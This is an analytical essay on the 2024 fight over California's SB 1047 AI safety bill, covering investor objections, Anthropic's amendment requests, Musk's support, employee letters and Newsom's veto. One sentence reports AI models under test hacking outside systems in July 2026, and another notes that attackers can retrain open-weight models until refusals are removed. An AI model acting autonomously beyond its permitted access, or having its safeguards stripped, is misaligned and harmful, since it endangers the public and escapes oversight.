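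Most AI startups could not have afforded to train a covered model, because a single covered training run had to cost more than $100 million in computing power alone. In an earlier letter, of 6 August, NVCA (2024) counted over 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020, or about $38 million each. A few very large fundraisings probably pull that average up.

Startups build on other companies' models. A startup that sells software for reviewing contracts, for example, can download an open-weight model, spend $50,000 fine-tuning it on legal documents, and run the result on rented machines. Engine (2024), a non-profit that speaks for startups, told Wiener that open-source models were valuable because they spare startups the expensive part of the work. If the next generation of models were available only through paid access, the startup would depend on a supplier that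 could raise its prices or launch a rival product.

SB 1047 placed no duties on the contract-review startup, but it could have discouraged or barred the developer of a covered model from publishing its weights. Engine made this point better than most in its letter, accepting that the bill would directly reach only a handful of developers but objecting to the effect on everyone who relied on them. Investors in startups had the same worry, and a16z also invested in open-source developers, so it could lose money on both. Investors would lose nothing if the law penalized attackers instead.

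### Would criminal law stop an attacker?

Ramaswamy pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. He said American law has normally begun to regulate technology when a product reaches consumers. He argued that rules on developers would add cost and uncertainty to prevent conduct that was already illegal. He also objected on constitutional grounds. Courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state, and he thought the benefits to California were "essentially nil".

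That estimate depends on how well criminal law can prevent attacks. The statutes he cited cover attempts and conspiracies as well as completed attacks, so the police can arrest a group that is still collecting materials. This is a serious deterrent to an attacker who is afraid of prison.

Someone willing to cause mass casualties may not be deterred by the threat of punishment. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 meant to die, and hijacking was already a crime. A hacking group that works for a foreign government can expect never to stand trial. A convicted attacker also could not pay for a $500 million blackout. Such people are limited mostly by their abilities, and a developer's safeguards are supposed to stop a model from adding to those abilities.

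After the 2001 attacks, the federal government also required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors. An investor could accept this example and still oppose SB 1047, because airlines operate the aircraft that hijackers want to seize. The equivalent for a power grid would be a duty on the utility, which is a downstream rule. Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, proposed something similar in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He called for investment in defensive AI so that the military and law enforcement could keep up with attackers. He thought models made familiar attacks such as phishing faster and more numerous without changing their nature.

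This is the investors' best answer, and it works well for ordinary cybercrime, because victims can fix their software and society can survive the attacks that get through. It works less well for the disasters SB 1047 addressed. Each utility can protect only its own systems, and an attacker needs to find only one utility that has failed to do so. There may be no defence to prepare in advance against a new biological weapon.

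Penalties for attackers also leave a gap, because one of the bill's critical harms involved a model doing serious damage while acting largely on its own. In that case, there may be nobody with criminal intent to prosecute. Midha considered this so unlikely that he compared it to *The Terminator*. But AI models under test hacked outside systems in July 2026, so the possibility can no longer be dismissed.

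Wiener complained that neither firm had said how else to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. That was a little unfair to Midha, who had proposed investing in defence two weeks earlier. A month later, Ramaswamy offered only the general advice that regulation should minimise "the risk of negative outcomes" without restricting innovation.

### Had American law left developers alone?

Ramaswamy wrote that regulation "at the developer level is effectively non-existent" in the tech industry. He attributed American success partly to businesses' freedom to research, develop and publish before their products reached the public.

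Medicines and aircraft have been regulated differently. A company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration to test a new drug on people, and approval to sell it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner's design before passengers fly in it. These examples weaken the lesson Ramaswamy drew, though they don't strictly contradict him, since he was writing about technology companies. American legislators have been willing to regulate developers before sale where a faulty product can kill people, a risk that most software never posed.

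The best reply is that regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and an aircraft for particular kinds of flight, but a general-purpose model has no particular use. A regulator that tried to approve a model for everything people might do with it would never finish. The law also regulates software by its use. A program that diagnoses disease may need clearance as a medical device, but the programming language it is written in does not.

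SB 1047 required much less than drug regulation does. Developers had to examine a short list of disasters, but they did not need official approval. In August 2024, four professors who supported the bill, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Hinton, called it the "bare minimum" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.

In its August letter, the investors' own trade association, NVCA, reminded legislators of a closer precedent, the reporting duties that President Biden's executive order placed on developers of certain powerful models. Those duties meant that "effectively non-existent" was no longer quite true of AI. It was still a fair description of the longer record, because the duties were less than a year old and required only information.

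Ramaswamy was right that SB 1047 would have departed from product liability law. Even under strict liability, where an injured person need not prove carelessness, a company is liable only for defective products it sells or distributes. SB 1047's duties began before training and applied even to models the developer never sold. Whether that is a fault depends on whether it is safe to wait until a model is sold before imposing duties on its developer.

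### What would the duties have cost?

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that compliance would favour large companies, which have lawyers on staff, over startups, which have to hire them. Its letter contained no estimate of the cost of compliance, the chance of a catastrophe, or how far the bill might reduce that chance, although its conclusion depended on comparing the cost with the reduction in risk.

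Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance, or $20 million in all. If the only disaster at issue would do $500 million of damage, the duties would have to cut its yearly probability by four percentage points to justify their cost, which would be hard to achieve. If it would do $50 billion of damage, a cut of 0.04 points would be enough. Someone who thinks such disasters are practically impossible will still reject the bill, but someone who gives them even a one in a hundred chance may not. Wiener and the investors disagreed largely about how likely such disasters were.

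As evidence that regulation drives companies away, Ramaswamy pointed out that California had ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs. Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere. All of this happened before SB 1047 existed, and the letter did not separate the effect of regulation from that of other factors, such as house prices.

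Wiener had answered that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer that did business in California. Ramaswamy replied that the text contained no such condition, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. Ramaswamy had a point about the drafting, since even the enrolled bill's definition of a developer does not mention California. A court would probably have applied the duties on release to a company offering its model to Californians, but it might have hesitated to apply the bill to a training run in Texas. However, a bill that applied only within California would also burden interstate commerce less, so this argument weakens his constitutional one.

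### Would the bill have covered startups?

The most important claim for founders backed by a16z was that SB 1047 would apply to them. Ramaswamy called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless," arguing that even young AI companies routinely exceeded it. His evidence was that many had raised well over $100 million, including several that a16z had funded.

Comparing a startup's total funding with the bill's cost threshold is a mistake, because the bill counted the market price of the computing power used to train a model, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explained in July. If a startup raised $150 million and split half of it evenly between computing for five models, each model would cost $15 million. For the bill to apply, the startup would also have to use more than 10^26 operations to train one of them, and Wiener said no publicly released model had used that many.

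Midha had made a related mistake in June when he asked whether the $100 million included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The bill already referred to the cost of "that quantity of computing power", meaning the power used to train the model in question, so salaries and data did not count.

Wiener overstated the opposite case when he wrote that startups were not covered. As Ramaswamy noted, the bill had no exemption for young or small companies. A startup that spent over $100 million on one sufficiently large training run would have had the same duties as Google, though few startups could afford that.

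Ramaswamy also predicted that the bill would soon cover many more models. He counted three existing models above "this threshold": Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. He meant the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, not to training a new one, so none of the three was a covered model.

He also gave a more useful figure, writing that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run used 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months, so the bill would soon have applied to the leading developers, as Wiener intended. That did not mean startups would be next. Ramaswamy compared the threshold to the export controls of the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" would now catch a smartphone. But those limits measured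 only speed, while SB 1047 also had a $100 million cost test, and cheaper chips would have brought models below it.

### Did fine-tuning have a threshold?

Andreessen Horowitz's letter was partly right about fine-tuning. It objected that the bill covered fine-tuned models "regardless of training costs", and in early August the bill set no minimum cost. It did set a minimum amount of computing power, which Ramaswamy quoted in the next paragraph. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, fine-tuning on that scale costs $30 million. If the price of computing fell by 90%, it would cost $3 million, and a well-funded startup could then have become a developer under the bill. Ramaswamy's argument about falling prices was therefore sound for fine-tuning until legislators added a $10 million minimum cost later that month.

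He was wrong to write that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. He relied on the definition of derivatives, which included copies modified without fine-tuning, however slightly. But the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection marked up in June defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one with enough computing power. The duties concerning smaller changes fell on the original developer, so the contract-review startup had none. The startup's real risk was that the original developer would stop publishing weights, as Engine described.

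### Could founders have gone to prison?

Y Combinator's letter, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024), warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". The bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have counted.

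Wiener was right about Y Combinator's claim, but a16z defended a more careful version. Ramaswamy accepted that perjury required a deliberate act, but the certificate had to describe the harms a model might "reasonably cause or enable", and nobody could state those precisely. An executive might worry that a prosecutor would later treat an omission as a lie. Honest executives would probably have been safe, but I expect their lawyers would still have been concerned.

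Ramaswamy expected those lawyers to list every conceivable danger, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. He cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure is associated with worse decisions by analysts. This is one of the best arguments in the letter, and it still applied after legislators removed the perjury clause in August, because the enrolled bill required a signed assessment of the critical harms a model might cause. A deliberate lie could still have been an offence. Calvin noted that existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would apply.

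### Did the shutdown duty reach downloaded copies?

Wiener told the investors that developers had to be able to shut down only the models under their control. Ramaswamy replied that the text did not limit the duty in this way, and he was correct on a literal reading. The committee's June version defined a full shutdown as stopping training, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the words about control applied only to the derivatives.

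But the same text defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. The duty therefore did not cover a copy that someone else had downloaded, because the developer did not control it. Wiener had the better reading of the whole bill, but a developer facing a penalty of 10% of its computing costs would not have wanted to depend on it. The enrolled bill removed the ambiguity by referring to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

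Ramaswamy's other complaints about shutdown were weaker. He feared that a "kill switch" would give hackers a way in, like a back door in encryption. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down by stopping the servers, without building anything into the model. He also thought every developer would need a switch, because developers could not know before training whether a model would be covered. But a company generally knows before training whether it will spend $100 million on computing power.

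### Did the bill create new liability?

Wiener argued that SB 1047 added little to developers' liability, since anyone harmed by a model could already sue. Ramaswamy answered that software companies usually have contracts with their users, and that in those cases California courts bar negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property. That rule would not protect a developer from a lawsuit by a family injured in a blackout, because the family had no contract with the developer and suffered more than a financial loss.

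Ramaswamy was right, though, that the bill gave the state new powers. Wiener had written that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. But the 3 July text, which a16z was reading in August, allowed penalties even when no harm had occurred. The August amendments narrowed the penalties but still did not limit them to catastrophes.

The table covers four other complaints in the a16z letter.

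| Complaint | The bill on 2 August | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| A court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model | True, after harm or at imminent risk | No mention of shutdown or deletion, though injunctions remained |
| "Reasonable assurance" is vague | The text explained only that it did not mean certainty | Reasonable care, with four factors for courts to consider |
| Officials could change the thresholds at will | True of the operations thresholds, but not of the $100 million | An existing agency held this power, subject to a board's approval |
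| Open-weight models get no protection | No exemption; open-source developers had a say in the rules | No exemption; a $10 million floor for fine-tuning |

In its campaign, a16z was badly wrong about startups and small modifications, but it also identified drafting problems, concerning shutdown and fine-tuning costs, that legislators then fixed. Lovely was therefore too sweeping in calling the campaign "as misleading as it gets" in *Lies and deception*. NVCA was less careful than a16z. In its letter of 6 August, it attacked a requirement to rule out any "hazardous capability", weeks after legislators had removed that requirement.

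### The principle that no amendment could meet

After the August amendments, eight organisations sent Newsom a joint letter, which the trade association NetChoice published. They included Engine, the Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. NetChoice (2024) and the other signatories credited the bill's supporters with good faith, but said the changes could not fix the bill's basic flaw, that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". This objection did not depend on claims that startups were covered or that founders might go to prison, so correcting those claims did not answer it.

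The signatories believed that laws against bad actors could deal with "any potential misuse of AI", and they called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill was written for models more powerful than any then available, and the record of weaker models is little evidence of how dangerous those would be. The signatories also cited research which concluded that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if that were right, a model would not need to act independently to help a person plan an attack.

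Opponents also meant different things by "misuse". Y Combinator wanted responsibility to rest "with those who abuse these tools". Engine preferred rules on harmful outputs or high-risk applications, and Midha wanted rules on both high-risk applications and malicious users. If California regulated applications of AI in fields such as medicine or lending, the duties would fall on many of the small companies that build these products, including companies that could never have afforded to train a covered model.

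Midha went furthest, asking for "zero liability at the model layer". California's existing negligence law has no exception for AI developers, so to grant this, legislators would have had to reject SB 1047 and also take away a right to sue that Californians already had.

The joint letter has a similar problem. Its signatories objected that developers would have to take "reasonable care" that their models did no harm, which is close to what negligence law already requires. They could consistently have opposed the audits, the safety protocols and the Attorney General's new powers while accepting negligence law. But if only the person who misuses a model should be liable for the damage, existing law was already wrong before SB 1047.

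## Why did Anthropic and Elon Musk take a more favourable view of SB 1047?

Unlike other critics of SB 1047, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, agreed that a law should bind the developers of the largest models and was willing for California to pass one. It mainly objected to the state enforcing detailed safety duties before anything had gone wrong. After legislators met many of its requests in August 2024, the company told Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, backed the bill a few days later but said much less about why.

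### What Anthropic asked for in July

Anthropic (2024) stated its position in a letter on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, wrote that Anthropic "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". He said the company would support the bill if legislators made every change he listed, and might or might not support it if they made only some of them.

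Dempsey largely agreed with the bill's supporters about the danger. He expected AI models to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, either by helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons or by acting destructively on their own. He also thought companies had too little incentive to manage these risks without regulation.

He wanted to keep what he called the bill's "safety core": large developers should have a written safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. Anthropic already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. The company had applied the policy to two major releases and found the burden reasonable for a business that could afford to train a covered model.

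The same experience made Anthropic wary of letting officials decide what such a plan should contain. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Dempsey called these plans "wet clay" and feared that the state would fix early guesses in law. He proposed three rules instead:

- A company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not prescribe its content.
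- Before any harm occurred, the state could enforce only honesty and transparency.
- After a catastrophe, the developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the disaster. This would apply even if someone else had misused the model.

His detailed requests would have left the state slightly more power than the second rule suggests. The Attorney General could also have sued a developer that did not follow its own protocol, and stepped in when a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

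Suppose a developer publishes a protocol that includes no test of whether its model can attack a power grid. Under the 3 July text, the state could have sued for a penalty over the inadequate protocol before anyone misused the model. Under Anthropic's scheme, the state could not object to the omission unless a catastrophe was imminent. If an attacker then used the model to cause a $600 million blackout, the developer would owe part of the damages if a court found that good practice included such a test and that leaving it out had contributed to the attack.

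### Is liability after a disaster enough?

Anthropic argued that developers understand their models better than officials do. A company that expects to pay for a disaster will look for safeguards that work, and can change them as soon as it learns something new. Dempsey added that the state would need no new agency. He also thought the approach should appeal to people who sincerely doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, since they could ignore the risk "at their own peril".

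That last argument is weak because a company that wrongly ignores the risk endangers other people as well as itself, and it may not be able to pay for the damage. A commenter on *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, imagined a developer worth $5 billion. It could pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of liability would give it good reason to prevent one. If the disaster did $400 billion of damage, the developer could pay at most 1.25%.

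Suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of the larger disaster by one percentage point. On average it would save society $4 billion but the developer only $50 million, because the developer cannot lose more than the $5 billion it has. A developer that considered only its own finances would not pay for it. The commenter concluded that the law has to penalise risky conduct itself, as it does when a nuclear power plant breaks safety rules without having an accident. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, which would work only if insurers could price the risk accurately.

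The LessWrong analysis also raises the question of who would judge a protocol's quality, since courts have no specialists in AI safety. This is a smaller problem, because courts could hear expert witnesses, as they do in medical cases. After a disaster they would also know which precaution had failed, while an official reading the protocol beforehand would have to guess. The main problem is that liability works worst for the largest disasters, which the bill was meant to prevent.

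### The laptop comparison

Trade associations and investors had argued that the maker of a general-purpose tool should not have to answer for its misuse. Dempsey agreed that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan a mass attack, a court would be right not to blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent this. But a laptop runs whatever its owner installs, whereas a developer can train an AI model to refuse requests such as one for code to break into a substation. Dempsey concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures to prevent them.

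This is a good reply to the Chamber of Commerce's comparison with an engine designer, because it identifies a relevant difference between a model and most other tools. It holds as long as the developer can reduce misuse at a reasonable cost, even if refusals sometimes fail.

The argument works best for companies that, like Anthropic, keep control of their models by keeping the weights private. If a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer has no more control than the laptop manufacturer.

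But the developer had control before it published the weights. It could have left dangerous material out of the training data, tested how easily other people could remove the refusals, or decided not to publish at all. A laptop manufacturer can also decide not to sell, but that would achieve nothing, because the terrorist could buy a similar laptop elsewhere. Withholding an open-weight model would also achieve nothing if the model is no better at planning attacks than those people can already download. If it is much better, publishing it may give attackers an ability they could not get elsewhere, and the comparison with a laptop fails.

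Anthropic's argument therefore supports requiring developers to investigate both kinds of model before release, but its point about refusals applies mainly to models that developers run themselves. The enrolled bill roughly followed this division, since only its shutdown duty was limited to copies the developer controlled.

Dempsey did not discuss open-weight models, and his liability rule could have been hard on their developers. If best practice among leading companies had come to include monitoring users, a developer that published its weights could not have done this, and after a catastrophe it might have had trouble persuading a court that its protocol was good enough.

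### Which requests did legislators adopt?

The Los Angeles Times reported that Wiener said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The table compares the company's requests with the enrolled bill.

| Anthropic's request | Outcome | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Let the quality of the protocol count in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted | One of four factors for the court |
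| Drop uniform public prices | Adopted | No such duty |
| Drop perjury | Adopted | No perjury clause |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the required assessment | Adopted | Exception for training and reasonable evaluation |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Frontier Model Division | Adopted | The Attorney General also gets a copy and can demand the full text |
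| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Partly adopted | Percentage penalties only for harm or imminent risk; injunctions for any violation |
| Abolish the Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Partly adopted | Division gone; the agency also writes binding audit rules |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage of a few copies | Partly adopted | No mention of either |
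| Set the fine-tuning floor at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted | $10 million |
| Ask for less exact and repeatable test plans | Partly adopted | No need to specify test results before training; records must still let others repeat the tests |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly adopted | Contractors need no reporting channel of their own, but may not silence or punish employees |
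| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from critical harms | Partly adopted | Exemption only where duties conflict with a federal contract |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused | Kept |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Refused | Kept |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Refused | Protection also covers reports of unreasonable risk |
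| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused | 72 hours |

Some of the partial concessions were smaller than they look. The enrolled bill set a flat $10 million floor for making companies responsible for models they modified, while Anthropic had wanted the floor to be 10% of the original model's cost. A model trained from scratch was covered only if it cost more than $100 million, so Anthropic's floor would always have been higher. For a $150 million model, it would have been $15 million. The bill therefore made more companies responsible for the models they modified than Anthropic had wanted.

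Legislators also adopted the clause on the quality of the protocol, but broadened it. Anthropic wanted courts to consider the protocol's quality after a catastrophe. In the enrolled bill, the four factors applied whenever a court had to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which could happen before any harm if someone sued for an injunction.

### The letter of 21 August

Anthropic (2024) gave its opinion of the amended bill on 21 August, the same day OpenAI sent Wiener its letter of opposition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version his company had proposed. He believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was not certain.

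Amodei thought the bill's clearest benefit was that every large developer would have to adopt a protocol and be honest about it. Some companies still had no protocol, and others had been vague about theirs. Nothing specifically stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. He also expected the liability provisions to encourage developers to study the risks of their models, and thought companies like his could manage the cost of compliance.

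He called the protocol a document "whose details are up to them", meaning the developers. This made the bill sound more flexible than it was, because the bill listed what a protocol had to contain. A developer could choose its own tests and safeguards, but the Attorney General could challenge those choices in court.

Amodei was more worried about audits. The Government Operations Agency could only advise developers on how to write their protocols, but it could issue binding rules for the auditors who checked them. A developer would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, but a critical public report could hurt it with customers or in court. The agency might therefore have been able to use its audit rules to impose standards it could otherwise only recommend. Amodei did not expect this to happen, but he found the bill's wording ambiguous.

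Anthropic's worry about audits arose from the August amendments, which removed several of its other worries. It had not complained about audits in July. According to LegiScan's copy of the 3 July text, the Frontier Model Division would only have issued guidance on how to conduct them.

Amodei also objected that the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any part of the bill before harm had occurred. He described the remaining pre-harm enforcement as much narrower than before. This was true of penalties, but the August amendments had removed the July text's limits on injunctions.

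In the second half of his letter, he described what any law on frontier models should contain. He supported transparency but warned that it would not be enough, because companies could announce "very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. To add a stronger incentive, he suggested liability for catastrophes, insurance regulation, or private regulators with a stake in preventing disasters. A year later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure.

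Amodei thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once companies had worked out which practices were best. But he also thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away, so it could happen before the rules were in place. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis had raised a similar problem with the July letter, arguing that if very powerful AI was two or three years away, governments should start building the agencies now, because that would take years too.

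Amodei partly agreed with OpenAI about which government should act. He accepted that national security risks might in theory be best left to the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. He also pointed out that California could use guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute in its own rules. This answered OpenAI's worry about scarce expertise better than Wiener's reply had, because a state that uses federal guidance needs fewer experts of its own.

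### Was it an endorsement?

Many reports treated Anthropic's August letter as support for SB 1047. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) said the company had "announced its support", and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* counted it among the bill's cautious supporters.

Amodei's August letter assessed the bill favourably but did not formally endorse it. The July letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in its subject line, but the August letter gave only the bill's number and author. Amodei listed pros and cons to inform Newsom's decision and did not ask him to sign. Anthropic had promised its support only if legislators made all the changes it requested, and they had not.

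### Did Anthropic weaken the bill?

Consumer Watchdog, a California consumer group, complained that legislators had loosened developers' liability on Anthropic's recommendation. The Attorney General had lost the power to sue for negligence before a catastrophe. The complaint is mostly right but overstates the change, since penalties for imminent threats and for smaller harms remained.

The LessWrong analysis had criticised the July requests along the same lines. It argued that the bill would lose its main means of preventing a disaster if the state could not sue over a grossly inadequate protocol. It acknowledged that the same power would have let the government impose unjustified costs, and expressed uncertainty about whether the bill was good overall. But in its view, someone trying to prevent an irreversible disaster would have wanted to keep early lawsuits, repeatable tests and broad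 whistleblower protection.

Anthropic's request on whistleblowers is the hardest to defend. Under its wording, the bill would not have protected an engineer who warned the Attorney General that a new model could help someone black out a region, if the company had told no lies and was following its published protocol. This would have been true even if the protocol was poor. Yet Anthropic also wanted the Attorney General to be able to act on an imminent catastrophic risk, and the state would often depend on somebody inside the company to learn of one.

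Dempsey argued that the broad wording invited spurious complaints that could leak trade secrets or disrupt a company over matters barely related to catastrophe. He added that Anthropic did not want to limit the protections already in California's Labor Code. Those mainly help employees who report a breach of the law, and in this example there might not be a breach. Legislators kept the broader protection.

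Anthropic had better reasons for narrowing penalties. Nobody could yet say with confidence which tests or safeguards worked best, so officials might have penalised a developer for a sensible choice. Amodei also feared that clumsy rules would give people a bad impression of all regulation of catastrophic risk. He thought SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had underrated this problem until very late.

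Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It already had a safety policy and was paying to carry it out, so a law that made its competitors do the same would have cost Anthropic less than it cost them. Russell Wald of Stanford thought the amendments might "appease a couple of leading AI companies". The amendments did help Anthropic, but legislators turned down several of its requests. Wiener had told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that he would not accept amendments that made the bill weak.

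William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), which they sent to Newsom and legislative leaders on 22 August, they disagreed with some of Anthropic's requests but approved of its approach. Anthropic had named specific problems, asked for changes and then judged the result, while they found OpenAI's complaints unconstructive.

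### Elon Musk's statement

On 26 August, Musk wrote on X, the social network he owns, that the decision was a "tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). He explained that for more than 20 years he had wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate any product or technology that may endanger the public.

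This is a reason to regulate AI, but not necessarily to regulate model developers. Somebody who wanted rules only for medical or military uses could have said the same. Musk did not mention liability, audits or open-weight models, so it's hard to tell what other rules on developers he would have accepted.

Musk supported SB 1047 even though his own company, xAI, stood to bear its costs. The bill would apply to xAI even if Musk carried out his pledge to leave California, according to *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill* (2024). Hetzner wrote that xAI had also just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis.

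Musk may have supported the bill to hurt OpenAI, but it would have been a clumsy way to attack a rival, because his own company, xAI, would have had the same duties. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, fallen out with Sam Altman and sued the company twice, and he announced his support five days after OpenAI opposed the bill. Hetzner mentioned the quarrel as background but did not claim that it explained Musk's post.

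Musk was also connected to the bill's sponsors through Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and ran the Center for AI Safety. The center's Action Fund was one of the bill's three sponsors. Hendrycks may have influenced Musk, but Musk had been warning about AI for years, and his stated reason is consistent with those warnings.

Musk wrote only for himself. Unlike Anthropic, xAI seems not to have published a letter setting out its position or asking for amendments. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, signed an open statement supporting the bill two weeks after Musk wrote, but that did not commit the company either.

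### Employees who backed the bill

Most people who signed the statement with Keele worked, or had worked, for other AI companies. On 9 September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta declared their support for it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They included Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than humans.

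The signatories expected the most powerful models to pose severe risks soon, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks and adopt reasonable safeguards.

For the employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, signing meant publicly contradicting their employers. Their view that testing was feasible deserves some weight against Meta's complaint that the necessary standards did not exist, because people who build and study these models know what tests they can run. But it doesn't settle which test results a court would accept. The 120 signatories were also self-selected, some had already left, and they made up a small fraction of those companies' staff.

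Employees had a direct interest in the bill's whistleblower protections. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that when they resigned, OpenAI had demanded that they give up the right ever to criticise it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars. They also accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. They argued that employees would be the first to know if their company did something seriously unsafe.

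They also responded to OpenAI's preference for federal rules. None of the federal measures OpenAI had cited protected whistleblowers or stopped a company from releasing a model that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. If Congress ever passed a serious law, it could override California's. They agreed with Wiener that developers had already voluntarily promised to do much of what the bill required, and thought the main change was that companies would have to show the public they were keeping those promises.

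## Does the veto message's case for regulating by use hold up?

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made two complaints about the bill. The first was that it covered too few models, because small ones might be just as dangerous as large ones. The remedy for that is to regulate more models. The second was that the bill ignored where people use a model and what they use it for. Only the second complaint supports a use-based law, and it applies much better to everyday harms than to the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

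### The argument and its concessions

Newsom's reasoning has four steps:

1. Rules on AI should follow the actual risk a system poses.
2. The cost of training a model and the number of computations do not measure that risk, since smaller, specialised models may prove equally dangerous or worse.
3. The risk depends on whether a system works in a high-risk environment, takes part in critical decisions or uses sensitive data.
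4. SB 1047 went by cost and computation and ignored the other three factors.

He never stated the third step outright, but his complaint that the bill left those factors out makes sense only if he thought they were a better guide to danger.

In the message, Newsom also conceded much to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He even accepted that California might have to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing.

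These concessions are hard to combine with a purely use-based law. A law that requires safety protocols before a catastrophe has to specify who must adopt them. A utility can write a protocol for its own control room, but only the developer can find out before release whether a new model would help people attack utilities. Newsom did not say whose protocols he meant.

Newsom also made the bill sound more intrusive than it was. He wrote that its Board of Frontier Models would "oversee the development of these models", but in the enrolled text the board's job was to approve thresholds, guidance and audit rules. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. This understates the bill, which also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it is closer to the text than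 Newsom's description.

### Small models are a reason to cover more models

Newsom was probably right that some small models are dangerous. A model that designs proteins is trained on a narrow set of data and needs far less computing power than a chatbot, but it might be more useful to a biologist who wants to cause harm. SB 1047 would have placed no duties on the developer of such a model.

The obvious answer is to give that developer duties too. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did something similar by setting its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but at 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 could have included a lower threshold of this kind, without the $100 million cost test. It would still have been an upstream rule, because the duty would have fallen on the developer however customers used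 the model.

Many of the bill's opponents would have strongly opposed this solution. If Newsom is right about small models, the law should cover some startups, and investors had spent the summer trying to prevent that.

Newsom feared that a law on large models alone would give the public "a false sense of security". Any law that deals with only part of a danger has this drawback, including the dozen or more AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. The veto left California without SB 1047's safeguards for large models and did nothing about small ones. People might be more alert with no law than with a partial one, but Newsom offered no evidence for that.

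### An attacker does not work in a high-risk setting

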